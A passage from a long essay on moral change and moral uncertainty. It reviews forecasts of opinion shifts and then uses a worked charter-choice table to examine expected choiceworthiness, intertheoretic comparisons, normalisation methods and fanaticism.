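The retrospective result is impressive, but people rated the arguments after much of the change had happened. The real forecast narrowly beat a forecast of no change, which was the test the researchers had set in advance, but it did no better than extending past trends. It got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of the opinions and explained 13 per cent of the variation in the changes.

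Several events could explain the method's poor performance. The pandemic forced the survey to move from home interviews to online forms, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol probably also shifted some opinions suddenly. When Strimling and colleagues removed 14 questions connected with these events, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 76 per cent of the time, explained 39 per cent of the variation, and did better than extrapolating past trends. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and anyone forecasting as far ahead as 2200 must expect many such events.

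*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to 33 issues in 94 societies. In the study, 965 people in the United States and Greece rated the arguments, and the researchers compared these ratings with changes in two international survey series. In the analyses planned in advance, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87 for ten issues in one series and 0.54 for fifteen in the other. With all the data it was 0.63, which corresponds to about 40 per cent of the variation. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and rose fastest, at a rate that would take a society from 30 to about 45 per cent acceptance in a decade.

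The theory clearly failed to predict the change in opinion on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. The arguments strongly favoured equal rights, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration changed the facts people were responding to. The theory also failed to predict the change in opinion on parents beating their children. Arguments about harm and fairness weigh against it, but in their data the share of people across 35 countries who thought it could be justified rose slightly.

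Success may also affect the ratings. Once a movement has won, people may find it natural to describe its cause in terms of fairness, so the spread of an opinion could produce its argument advantage as well as the reverse. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) partly answers this worry. In its experiment, 375 people were given arguments on nine issues, and the results supported the idea that arguments about harm and fairness can sway both liberals and conservatives. But the experiment tested persuasion in one sitting, which is different from a change in a country's morals over decades.

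Recent American polls are an indirect check, since they come from a different survey. In Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable is 62 per cent. It had risen from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022. Most of the decline came from Republicans, whose acceptance fell by 21 points, while Democrats hardly changed. In the theory's model, conservatives should keep moving towards the liberals as long as the liberals are ahead of them. They can move away only if something outside the model pushes them, such as party leaders, whom the theory deliberately ignores. (Republicans in 2026 are also not exactly the same people as Republicans in 2022.)

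Gallup has said it has no firm answer on whether the wider retreat from permissive views will last. The Swedish group's forecasts run to 2030. If acceptance has still not recovered by then on the issue where the theory should work best, it will be hard to dismiss the decline as temporary.

Even a successful forecast would identify only the practices people will come to condemn, and those may not be the ones that are wrong. The theory ranks arguments by how many people they move, so it would never identify a practice whose main fault was disloyalty or desecration. Its forecasts will therefore tend to agree with Karnofsky's guidelines, and this agreement adds little support to either.

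Some researchers have tried to teach machines the direction of moral change from old books. In 2024 Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, a set of language models further trained on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They tested other systems on following changes in values from century to century, predicting the next change, and coping with the influence that AI and human values have on each other. The project was limited because the researchers built the "medieval" models from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern writing, and because the books came mostly from the small minority who could write. In a later study of lock-in, the group took up the third task and examined whether chatbots might stop moral opinion from changing.

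### The case of meat

Industrial meat production is the candidate these methods identify most often. It shows Appiah's signs: the arguments against it are old, many people defend it by saying that humans have always eaten meat, and few customers want to see a slaughterhouse. It is also wrong by Karnofsky's guidelines. By Williams's calculation, it is an enormous wrong even if pigs are only slightly conscious, provided the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. A change in values that ended it would also pass Hopster's test. Jains have refused meat for more than two thousand years, and cheap substitutes would make it easier for others to condemn meat, because they would no longer need it.

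Opinion about other uses of animals may be moving the same way. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, drawn from the same 2026 poll, reports that acceptance of medical testing on animals is at a record low, with Americans almost evenly divided on it. But 57 per cent still accept wearing fur, and Gallup did not ask about meat.

A decision-maker shouldn't add these findings together as if they were independent evidence. Karnofsky assumes that animal suffering counts, and Williams's figure depends on the assumption that animal consciousness does. Appiah's signs require neither assumption, but they would have led people to condemn beer. The findings do give her good reason to find out what pigs experience and to hear the best moral defence of eating them. If she still cannot decide, she might end with a credence of 0.3 that killing them for food is a serious wrong. That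 wouldn't justify calling her neighbours criminals, but it is high enough that she shouldn't plan a century of farming as though the question were settled.

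## Setting out moral disagreement as a decision table

A legislator who has a credence of 0.3 that killing pigs for food is seriously wrong still has to vote on farm policy. Most long-term decisions involve several such doubts, and it helps to write them down together. Suppose a wealthy founder is drafting the charter of a fund that will spend its income for a thousand years. Charter A irrevocably commits the fund to human welfare, and charter B to wild nature. Charter C divides the money between the two and lets each generation amend the terms.

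The founder takes three moral theories seriously. According to the welfare theory, all that matters is how well people's lives go. According to the nature theory, wild species and places matter for their own sake. According to the self-government theory, each generation has a right to choose its own purposes.

| Moral theory | Her credence | A: human welfare | B: wild nature | C: mixed and amendable |
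|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Nature | 0.35 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Self-government | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The layout follows MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which calls the ratings *choiceworthiness*, meaning how strongly a moral theory favours an option.

### Filling in the table

The options should exclude one another and cover everything the founder could do. Her list is incomplete, since she could also give all the money away now or write a mixed charter that nobody may amend. C differs from A and B both in its purpose and in being open to change, so she can't tell which difference explains its score of 6 under the nature theory. Adding the unamendable mixed charter as a fourth column would separate the two effects.

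The ratings also contain forecasts. The welfare theory's 7 for C depends on what later generations would do with their power to amend it. MacAskill and colleagues mostly assume that the facts are known, to keep the moral problem separate. The founder doesn't know how a charter will turn out, so each of her ratings has to be an average over the possible outcomes.

Some theories only rank the options. The nature theory might rank B first, C second and A last, which leaves open whether C is nearly as good as B. The table also assumes that the ratings show how much better one option is than another. Under the welfare theory, moving from B to C gains 7 points, while moving from C to A gains only 3. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so ratings of 100, 50 and 85 would express the same theory as 10, 0 and 7. A 10 in the welfare row therefore need not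 represent as much value as a 10 in the nature row, but the table assumes that both rows use the same scale.

Even without a rule for choosing, the founder can cross out any option that rates lower than a rival under at least one theory and higher under none. She could cross out a charter rated 6, 5 and 9, because C rates higher in every row. She can't eliminate A, B or C this way, since each has the highest rating under one theory.

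The choice of rows can matter as much as the numbers in them. Suppose she splits the welfare theory into two versions, one that adds up everyone's welfare and one that gives priority to the worst off, and gives each a credence of 0.20. The nature theory is now the most credible on her list, although she has not changed her mind about anything. If she followed the most credible theory, she would switch from A to B.

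### What a credence in a moral theory means

The founder's credence in the welfare theory is 0.40 if she is as confident in it as she would be of drawing a red ball from an urn with 40 red balls and 60 black ones. If fundamental moral truths hold necessarily, as philosophers generally think, the theory is true in every case or in none, so 0.40 can't be a frequency. Few people can be so exact about ethics. A range of 0.3 to 0.5 would be more honest, and she should check whether her choice changes within it.

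For a moral realist, the 0.40 is confidence that the welfare theory is true. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, argues that moral uncertainty doesn't go together with confident belief in realism, and offers three concepts that might replace moral uncertainty. The first is uncertainty about one's idealised values, so that 0.40 would be the founder's estimate of the chance that she would accept the welfare theory after reflecting well. The second is having under-defined values, in which case there may be nothing yet for her to estimate, and 0.40 would be false precision. The third is uncertainty about metaethics.

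Expressivists have more trouble explaining the numbers, because someone's credence that an act is wrong is separate from how wrong the act would be. The founder may be certain that wasting a little of the fund's money is slightly wrong, and only half sure that destroying a wilderness is gravely wrong. If a moral judgment is just an attitude of disapproval, it is hard to see how the strength of that attitude could represent both quantities. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a significant problem for such views.

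### Where the credences come from

The founder might begin with arguments and test them against cases. One argument for the welfare theory is that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. The philosopher Richard Routley challenged this by imagining the last man on Earth destroying every plant and animal he can before he dies. If this seems wrong, even though no person will ever suffer from it, the welfare theory has left something out. But the founder may react this way only because she grew up loving forests, so she should give the reaction less weight than she first would. Suppose she ends with credences of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

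She then consults advisers who have thought about the question as long as she has, and finds that their credences average 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35. If she trusts their judgment as much as her own, she might take the midpoint, which gives the 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the table. She should move less toward their average if the advisers all studied under one teacher, and more if they know arguments she hasn't heard.

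MacAskill and colleagues add a reason for modesty that doesn't depend on disagreement. In psychological studies, people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and experts did no better than others. Nobody can run the same test on moral beliefs, but someone who is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and rejects it a year later was probably overconfident.

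Bias can come from money, upbringing, friends or a taste for a certain kind of reasoning. People who like to quantify things may neglect whatever they can't count, which is a particular danger for someone using a table. The welfare theory is easy to put into numbers, and the founder may find it more credible for that reason alone. Knowing about a bias often fails to correct it, so it would help more to have someone who holds the nature theory fill in that theory's row.

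Surveys of philosophers provide a rough outside check. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, describes the latest large one, which 1,785 English-speaking philosophers answered. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each view, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse several answers.

| Question | Share of respondents |
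|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 34% |
| Environmental ethics | Non-anthropocentric 51%, anthropocentric 42%, other 11% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Omnivorism 48%, vegetarianism 26%, veganism 18%, other 13% |
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62%, moral anti-realism 26%, other 13% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists believe in duties that can hold even when breaking them would produce better results, and virtue ethicists start from good character. No family of theories has a majority in the survey, which is a reason to be wary of a credence of 0.9 in any of them. The survey is less useful for filling in the founder's rows, because the 51 per cent who reject a human-centred environmental ethics include people who care about animal suffering but not wilderness, and none of the questions covered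 whether one generation may bind another.

The share of philosophers who favour a theory measures how many lean towards it, not how confident they are in it. If every philosopher had a credence of 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in its rival, and reported the way they leaned, a survey would find unanimous support for the first. According to LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), which announces a paper by Lewis Ross, philosophers are notoriously sceptical about deferring to one another. Seventy per cent of those who answered the relevant PhilPapers question think that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, the founder may sometimes keep her view after learning that others reject it, but she still has to consider whether she is the one who is mistaken.

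### What is right and what is reasonable

MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a woman, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will live at a welfare level of 50, and if Charlotte gets it, she will live at 100. If Susan splits it, both will live at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a person's.

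If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, Susan should give the whole drug to Anne, and splitting it is slightly wrong. If Charlotte's welfare counts fully, Susan should give the whole drug to Charlotte, and splitting it is slightly wrong because it produces a value of 98 instead of 100. Susan therefore knows that splitting the drug is not the right act. It still seems the reasonable thing to do, because giving the whole drug to either patient carries a 50% chance of a very serious wrong.

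MacAskill and colleagues call an option *appropriate* if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would not prefer any other. Susan can conclude that splitting is appropriate without changing her credence in either view of chimpanzees, so whether an option is appropriate must be a different question from whether it is right. The founder would be in much the same position if she gave up the self-government theory. C would then be second best according to both remaining theories, but she might still have good reason to choose it.

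### The case against counting moral credences

Some philosophers deny that a person's moral credences affect what she ought to do. Harman (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that if they did, someone certain of a false moral view would be acting as she ought when she followed it, and so could not be blamed. Harman's counterexample is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. She thinks that knowing he is killing innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy.

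In another of her cases, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If small credences in grave wrongs count, it seems Bob should break his promise. Harman says he should teach her, because he knows he would otherwise be treating her worse than her brother for being female. On her view, what we ought to do usually depends on our beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is true, so the founder's credence column would be irrelevant.

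Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the numbers should be the probabilities of the moral claims, which can differ from the agent's credences. He puts the probability of the speaker's view at about zero, so that view gives Bob no reason to break his promise. This lets an outsider criticise Bob, but it doesn't help Bob much, since he would write down 0.1 as his best estimate of the probability. It also means a reviewer can fault the founder's credences as well as how she uses them.

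In reply, MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses nobody. But they think it would be unfair to blame Susan for avoiding a serious risk, because she examined the facts and the arguments as well as she could. Harman would not accept diligence as a general excuse. She thinks Max could have reflected as much as most people do and still be to blame for the killings.

The founder has not yet acted and has to decide what to do, whoever is right about Max. The advice to follow the true theory doesn't tell her what to do. Sepielli argues that she needs to know what would count as her best try at doing what she has reason to do, and that she can't work this out without considering how likely each theory is. I find this convincing, and she can accept it without thinking that good intentions excuse everything.

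Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, objects to the motive behind playing it safe morally. He compares Carla, who puts syrup in a cake although the bottle might contain arsenic, with Martha, who eats steak although she isn't quite certain that eating meat is permissible. Carla is reckless because she might poison people. Martha knows what happens to the cow and has concluded, correctly in Weatherson's story, that eating it is not wrong. If she refused the steak just to be safe, she would be acting out of concern for morality as such, which Weatherson, following Michael Smith, calls a fetish. He thinks a good person rescues a child from a river out of concern for the child, not out of a desire to do whatever is right.

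Weatherson's argument needs the premise that acting on moral uncertainty always involves this motive, which Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, identifies as one of the crucial premises. The premise seems false of the founder. She can hesitate to sacrifice a forest out of concern for the forest itself, because it might matter. MacAskill and colleagues also see nothing wrong with caring both about doing right and about what makes acts right. They note that Weatherson himself allows people to hold back from an act because it might be cowardly, which concedes that some moral uncertainty matters.

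Weatherson also draws an analogy with self-interest, in which a man who gets nothing from art walks past a gallery, although he gives some credence to the theory that appreciating beauty makes a life go better. The man doesn't seem irrational. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that he could probably spend the time on something he enjoys more. If he had two equally long and easy routes home, and only one passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one.

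Weatherson mainly criticises the argument that people should avoid meat or abortion because abstaining is certainly permissible and the alternative might not be. The founder has no such safe option, because A, B and C are each bad, or worse than another option, according to at least one theory. She can still compare the risks of the three options.

### One uncertain person and a divided board

Suppose a board of a hundred trustees has to choose the charter. Forty are certain of the welfare theory, thirty-five of the nature theory and twenty-five of the self-government theory. Writing these shares in the credence column would reproduce the founder's table exactly, even though no trustee is uncertain about which theory is right. If all hundred instead shared the founder's credences, they would all be uncertain but would have no moral disagreement.

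Shares and credences respond to different things. If fifty more supporters of the nature theory joined the board, its share would rise from 35 to about 57 per cent, though nobody would have learned anything about nature. The founder should change her credence only when she meets a new argument or other evidence. (The newcomers' opinions could be evidence, but not if someone recruited them for holding those opinions.)

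People also have claims that theories don't have. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, observe that moral disagreements often seem both reasonable and intractable. Trustees who disagree in this way may owe one another a hearing, a vote or a compromise, and a minority can complain if the majority always gets its way. The founder owes nothing to the nature theory, so giving wild nature 35 per cent of the money merely to be fair to the theory would not treat anyone more fairly. She may also ignore a theory once she is certain it is false, but a trustee keeps her vote even if all her colleagues are certain that she is wrong.

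The board's table also leaves out nearly everyone the charter will affect, because people not yet born have no share. The founder can at least represent their claims through the self-government theory. But if future people have a right to decide for themselves, that right limits what the trustees may do, even if only a quarter of the trustees believe in it.

### Credences that vary with the situation

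Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat the two cases alike. They want AI systems to respect a society's range of moral views, and they use the share of people who favour a theory as its credence. They then propose adjusting that credence for each action according to the circumstances.

Szabo and Modgil give the example of a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or, in the left-hand room, a stock of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and a rule-based theory with 0.4. The robot has little time or computing power to predict whether the blockade will continue, so for the left room they multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1. After rescaling the credences to add up to 1, utilitarianism has about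 0.13 and the rule-based theory 0.87. For the right room, where the result is easy to predict, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

The method can reject an option that every theory prefers. In a second version, one utilitarian theory rates the left room 1 and the right room 0, and another, which also uses rules, rates them 4 and 3. Both theories favour the left room, but the adjusted credences in the first and second theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. If the robot multiplies each rating by the matching credence and adds the results, the left room scores 2.2 and the right room about 2.61, so it chooses the right room.

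Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit a larger share of men than of women overall although every department admits a larger share of women, and they don't think the result counts against their approach. I think it does. The paradox arises because men and women apply to the departments in different proportions, but the robot faces only one choice, and no theory it takes seriously favours the right room.

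The trouble comes from using the credence to express doubt about a forecast. A theory is as likely to be true of one room as of the other. The robot doesn't know whether the blockade will last, and that uncertainty belongs in the rating of the left room. Likewise, the founder's doubts about what an irrevocable charter would do for human welfare over a thousand years should affect the 10 for A, not the 0.40.

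## Deciding by expected moral value

Once the founder has adjusted the ratings for her doubts about the facts, she can combine the three theories. The rule philosophers discuss most is *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. For each charter, she multiplies each theory's rating by her credence in that theory and adds the results. She then chooses the charter with the highest total.

A: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 4.0

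B: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.5

C: 0.40 × 7 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.4

C comes first by a wide margin, although she has only 0.25 credence in the one theory that ranks it best. A is the charter most likely to be the right choice, but two of the three theories rate it lowest.

### The analogy with factual risk

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart considered and rejected the rule that people should choose whatever is most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. She is 51 per cent confident that causing harm is no worse than failing to prevent it. If she is right, doing nothing would be slightly wrong, but if she is mistaken, causing the harm would be gravely wrong. Causing the harm is more likely to be right, but it seems reckless.

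The example shows that the size of a possible wrong matters, but many rules besides multiplying and adding would take account of it. In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) acknowledge that people had often treated multiplying and adding as the default without much positive argument for it.

The main argument is an analogy with factual risk. Andrew Sepielli pointed out that people can be uncertain about biology, history or next week's weather, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own theory of decision. Anyone who wants a separate one for morality has to say what makes morality special. It can't be that moral truths are necessary, because mathematical truths are necessary too. Someone who has never worked out the thousandth decimal of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. (It is a 9.)

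MacAskill and colleagues also imagine Sophie, who is sure that she must not eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

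The analogy supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't show that multiplying and adding is right for either. MacAskill and colleagues accept this. If people should be averse to risk when unsure of the facts, they should be equally averse to it when unsure of morality. The analogy also assumes a common standard of value, which factual cases usually supply. A doctor who weighs a cure against a side effect values both by her own standards, whereas the founder is adding numbers from three different standards.

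### What could fix the unit

The arbitrary zero of each theory's scale does no damage, since adding 5 to every welfare rating raises all three totals by 2. The arbitrary unit is another matter. If the founder multiplies the welfare theory's ratings by a positive number *k*, the totals become

A = 4*k*, B = 4.5, C = 2.8*k* + 4.6

A overtakes C when 1.2*k* exceeds 4.6, or when *k* is above about 3.8. She can't determine from the welfare theory's ranking of the charters whether *k* is above or below 3.8. She needs an *intertheoretic comparison*, a comparison of how much is at stake according to different theories.

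Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons are possible. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness. Total utilitarians favour it and average utilitarians oppose it. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, a decision-maker following the rule should adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view. With other exchange rates between the two units, the average view instead dominates choices about smaller populations.

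But some comparisons look easy. Suppose one utilitarian counts only human welfare and another also counts the welfare of all other sentient animals. They agree about people, so it is natural to give a human life the same value in both theories and conclude that more is at stake if animals count. Sepielli and Jacob Ross both proposed using such *shared judgements* to fix the unit.

Sepielli once proposed as a general formula that if two theories agree on the ratio between two gaps in value, we should treat each gap as the same size in both theories. MacAskill and colleagues show that this formula contradicts itself. They compare utilitarianism with a theory that gives priority to the worse off by valuing each life at the square root of its length. On both theories, saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. For people aged 16 who would live to 25, saving one is worth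 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the priority scale, so one priority unit equals nine utilitarian units. For people aged 64 who would live to 73, the gains are 9 and about 0.54, so one priority unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. Sepielli has withdrawn the formula.

The founder's theories share even less, because nothing the nature theory values has value of its own under the welfare theory. She might still connect them through a mixed view. Suppose she is sure that if people and wild places both mattered, the human gain from choosing A over B would be worth twice the natural loss. If each value would stay the same without the other, *k* is 2, and C still scores higher, 10.2 to 8.0. MacAskill and colleagues see nothing irrational in reasoning this way, but it can fail when someone has several mixed views. For example, no single set of units fits three views if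 a unit of pleasure is worth one of knowledge on the first, a unit of knowledge is worth one of beauty on the second, and a unit of beauty is worth two of pleasure on the third.

Ordinary moral reactions can at least narrow the range. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor, and that failing to do so is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Most people think someone should spend $3,200 to save a drowning child, even if the money removes only a one-in-ten chance of death. MacAskill and colleagues infer that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a credence of 0.1 in his view is enough to make giving appropriate. When the money removes only a one-in-a-hundred chance, people are much less sure. The ratio may therefore be below 100, in which case someone with a credence under 0.01 may keep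 the money. This method is rough, but it is better than concluding that everyone should give because giving is certainly permissible. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) criticizes philosophers for drawing practical conclusions from moral uncertainty too simplistically.

### A scale that belongs to no theory

MacAskill and colleagues think moral reasons have a strength that does not depend on any theory, much as two theories of physics can disagree about the mass of the same object. Two moral theories could then rank every option the same way and still differ in how much is at stake. Their example is a woman who has always valued her family above strangers and comes to value everyone equally. She may have decided that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter more. Both views rank her options the same way, but the second gives every life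 higher stakes. They call the higher-stakes theory an *amplified* version of the other.

On this account, the founder doesn't have to find the one correct *k*. She can spread her credence in the welfare theory over several amplifications of it. But the result depends on which ratings she rescales. Suppose she thinks *k* is 1 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. If she multiplies the welfare ratings by *k*, its mean is 4.8, and A beats C by 19.2 to 18.0. With the same ratios and probabilities, she could instead hold the welfare ratings fixed and divide the other theories' ratings by *k*. The mean of 1/*k* is 0.81, and C beats A by 6.5 to 4.0.

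An independent scale would settle which ratings to hold fixed, if she could tell where each theory sits on it. MacAskill and colleagues concede that she can find this out only by the usual methods of ethics, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. People who are confused about *k* will probably find those intuitions confusing too.

### Equal ranges and equal variance

A founder who gives up on finding *k* can set it by convention, which philosophers call *normalisation*. Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. The founder had already done this without noticing when she scored the charters from 0 to 10 under each theory, so her total of 7.4 for C depends on Lockhart's convention.

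Lockhart defended equal ranges as fair to competing theories, like giving every voter one vote. Sepielli replied that the choice was arbitrary, since one could as easily equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. He also thought it was inappropriate to apply fairness to theories. MacAskill and colleagues agree with him when there is a fact about how much is at stake. When there isn't, they think theories with equal credence should have equal influence, so that the method doesn't favour one of them.

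Equalising ranges fails that test. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 0.01 in a strict theory that classes every act only as permitted or forbidden. If she equalises the ranges over every conceivable choice, lying to a murderer at the door is as bad on the strict theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one. She would then have to tell the truth, even if her credence in the strict theory were one in a hundred million.

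William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue for equalising the *variance* instead, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). Variance measures how widely a theory's ratings spread around their mean. If a theory gives *n* options the ratings *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, with mean μ, then

σ² = [(*r*₁ − μ)² + … + (*r*ₙ − μ)²] / *n*

and each rating *r* becomes (*r* − μ)/σ. The welfare theory's ratings have a mean of 5.67 and a σ of 4.19, so 10, 0 and 7 become 1.03, −1.35 and 0.32. Multiplying the original ratings by *k* multiplies μ and σ by *k* as well, which leaves the new ratings unchanged. Weighted by the founder's credences, the scores are about −0.32 for A, −0.18 for B and 0.51 for C, whatever *k* is.

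The case for variance starts from theories that rate all options equally and so never affect a decision. If we plot each theory as a point, with one coordinate for each option, these theories form a line. A theory's distance from that line is proportional to σ, so equalising σ puts every theory equally far from the theories that have no influence. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes a method that equalises the gap between each theory's best option and its mean. C also wins by that method, but MacAskill and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to theories on which most options are nearly as good as the best and a few are terrible.

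All these methods depend on which options she counts. Suppose someone proposes charter D, which would use the money to turn the last wild places into farmland and put a council in charge that no later generation could remove. D scores 5 on the welfare theory and −90 on both the nature and self-government theories. It scores below A on every theory, so nobody would choose it.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
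|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges, without D | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.4 | |
| Equal ranges, with D | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Equal variance, without D | −0.32 | −0.18 | 0.51 | |
| Equal variance, with D | 0.77 | −0.22 | 0.55 | −1.09 |

Just adding D to the options makes A the winner. D is so bad on two of the theories that, once she rescales them, the differences between the other charters on those theories shrink almost to nothing, and the result depends almost entirely on the welfare theory. A trustee who wanted A could therefore get it by proposing a morally terrible amendment.

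Listing the same option twice also changes the result. If the founder counted "sign C on Monday" and "sign C on Tuesday" separately, σ for the self-government theory would rise from 4.11 to 4.24 while it fell for the other two, and self-government would lose influence. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a weight that its copies share. This solves the problem for copies but not for D, which is a different charter. Counting every conceivable option, available or not, would stop D's arrival from mattering, but nobody could do the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to count only the available options and accept that the choice between two charters may depend on whether a third is available.

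A better normalisation would be hard to find. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences must either depend on irrelevant alternatives or let one theory dictate the outcome. The author, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, adds that in a certain sense their search for a principled method failed.

### Unlikely theories with enormous stakes

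Suppose the founder hears of a fourth theory, gives it a credence of 0.01, and scales her other credences by 0.99 to make room. The theory rates A at 1,000 and the other charters at 0. A now scores 0.99 × 4.0 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 14.0, and C scores 0.99 × 7.4, or about 7.3. She would have to commit the fund irrevocably for a thousand years because of a theory she is 99 per cent sure is false. Even if her credence in the theory were only 0.0001, A would still score highest if the theory rated it above about 34,000.

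Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that unlikely hypothesis rightly dominated any estimate of the harm the test might do. They think the best way to handle tiny chances of disaster in factual cases, whatever it turns out to be, will probably work for moral theories too.

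In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) doubts that the solutions transfer so easily. Each change to the rule in the table restores charter C but has a drawback.

| Change to the rule | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| Limit ratings to 100 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Weight the chance of doing better by its square | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Ignore credences below 0.02 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Equalise variance | −0.31 | 0.50 |
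| Use the median rating | 0 | 7 |

One could limit ratings by insisting that every credible theory has a highest possible rating. Baker objects that some don't. If a theory holds that each additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount, its ratings have no maximum, and the founder can't add one merely for convenience. She can leave the theories unchanged and limit her own response to them, for example by replacing each rating *x* with 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which hardly alters small ratings and never passes 100. But then she can't tell large stakes from very large ones. Baker imagines a credence of 0.49 in a theory that rates one option at 100,000 and 0.51 in a theory that rates another at 10,000, with each theory rating the other option at 0. Both high ratings become almost exactly 100, so the less important option is chosen because the credence in its theory is slightly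 higher.

A risk-averse founder could follow Lara Buchak's theory of risk and score a charter by starting from its worst rating and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. This raises the rating A needs from the fourth theory to win, but it doesn't remove the problem, because A still wins once that rating exceeds about 48,000.

Ignoring small credences removes the problem, but Baker lists several objections. For instance, the founder would have to treat a lottery that offers a tiny chance of doom and otherwise a penny as a free penny. Whether a view falls below the cut-off also depends on how she divides up the theories. A view with a credence of 0.05 counts, but if its supporters disagree over details and she lists five versions at 0.01 each, she ignores all five.

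She could instead exclude theories that she *knows* to be false, just as people know that a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for their wallet is lying. Baker doubts that anyone knows that every theory with enormous stakes is false. An amplified theory ranks all options the same way as the modest version, so any example that counts against one also counts against the other.

Equal variance prevents domination by removing all differences in stakes between theories. The fourth theory would have had the same influence if it had rated A at 1 instead of 1,000. Baker compares Singer's view with Dudeism, a religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches its followers to take it easy. Someone who finds the two views equally credible should surely spend much more time helping the poor than bowling, but equal variance gives both views the same influence.

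Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define fanaticism mathematically, and propose replacing the average with the median or with a mean that leaves out the most extreme ratings. The fourth theory can't change the founder's medians. But the welfare theory, which has a credence of 0.40, couldn't lower B's median of 4 either, even if it implied that B would ruin a billion lives. The median therefore ignores too much in order to limit the influence of a theory with a credence of 0.01.

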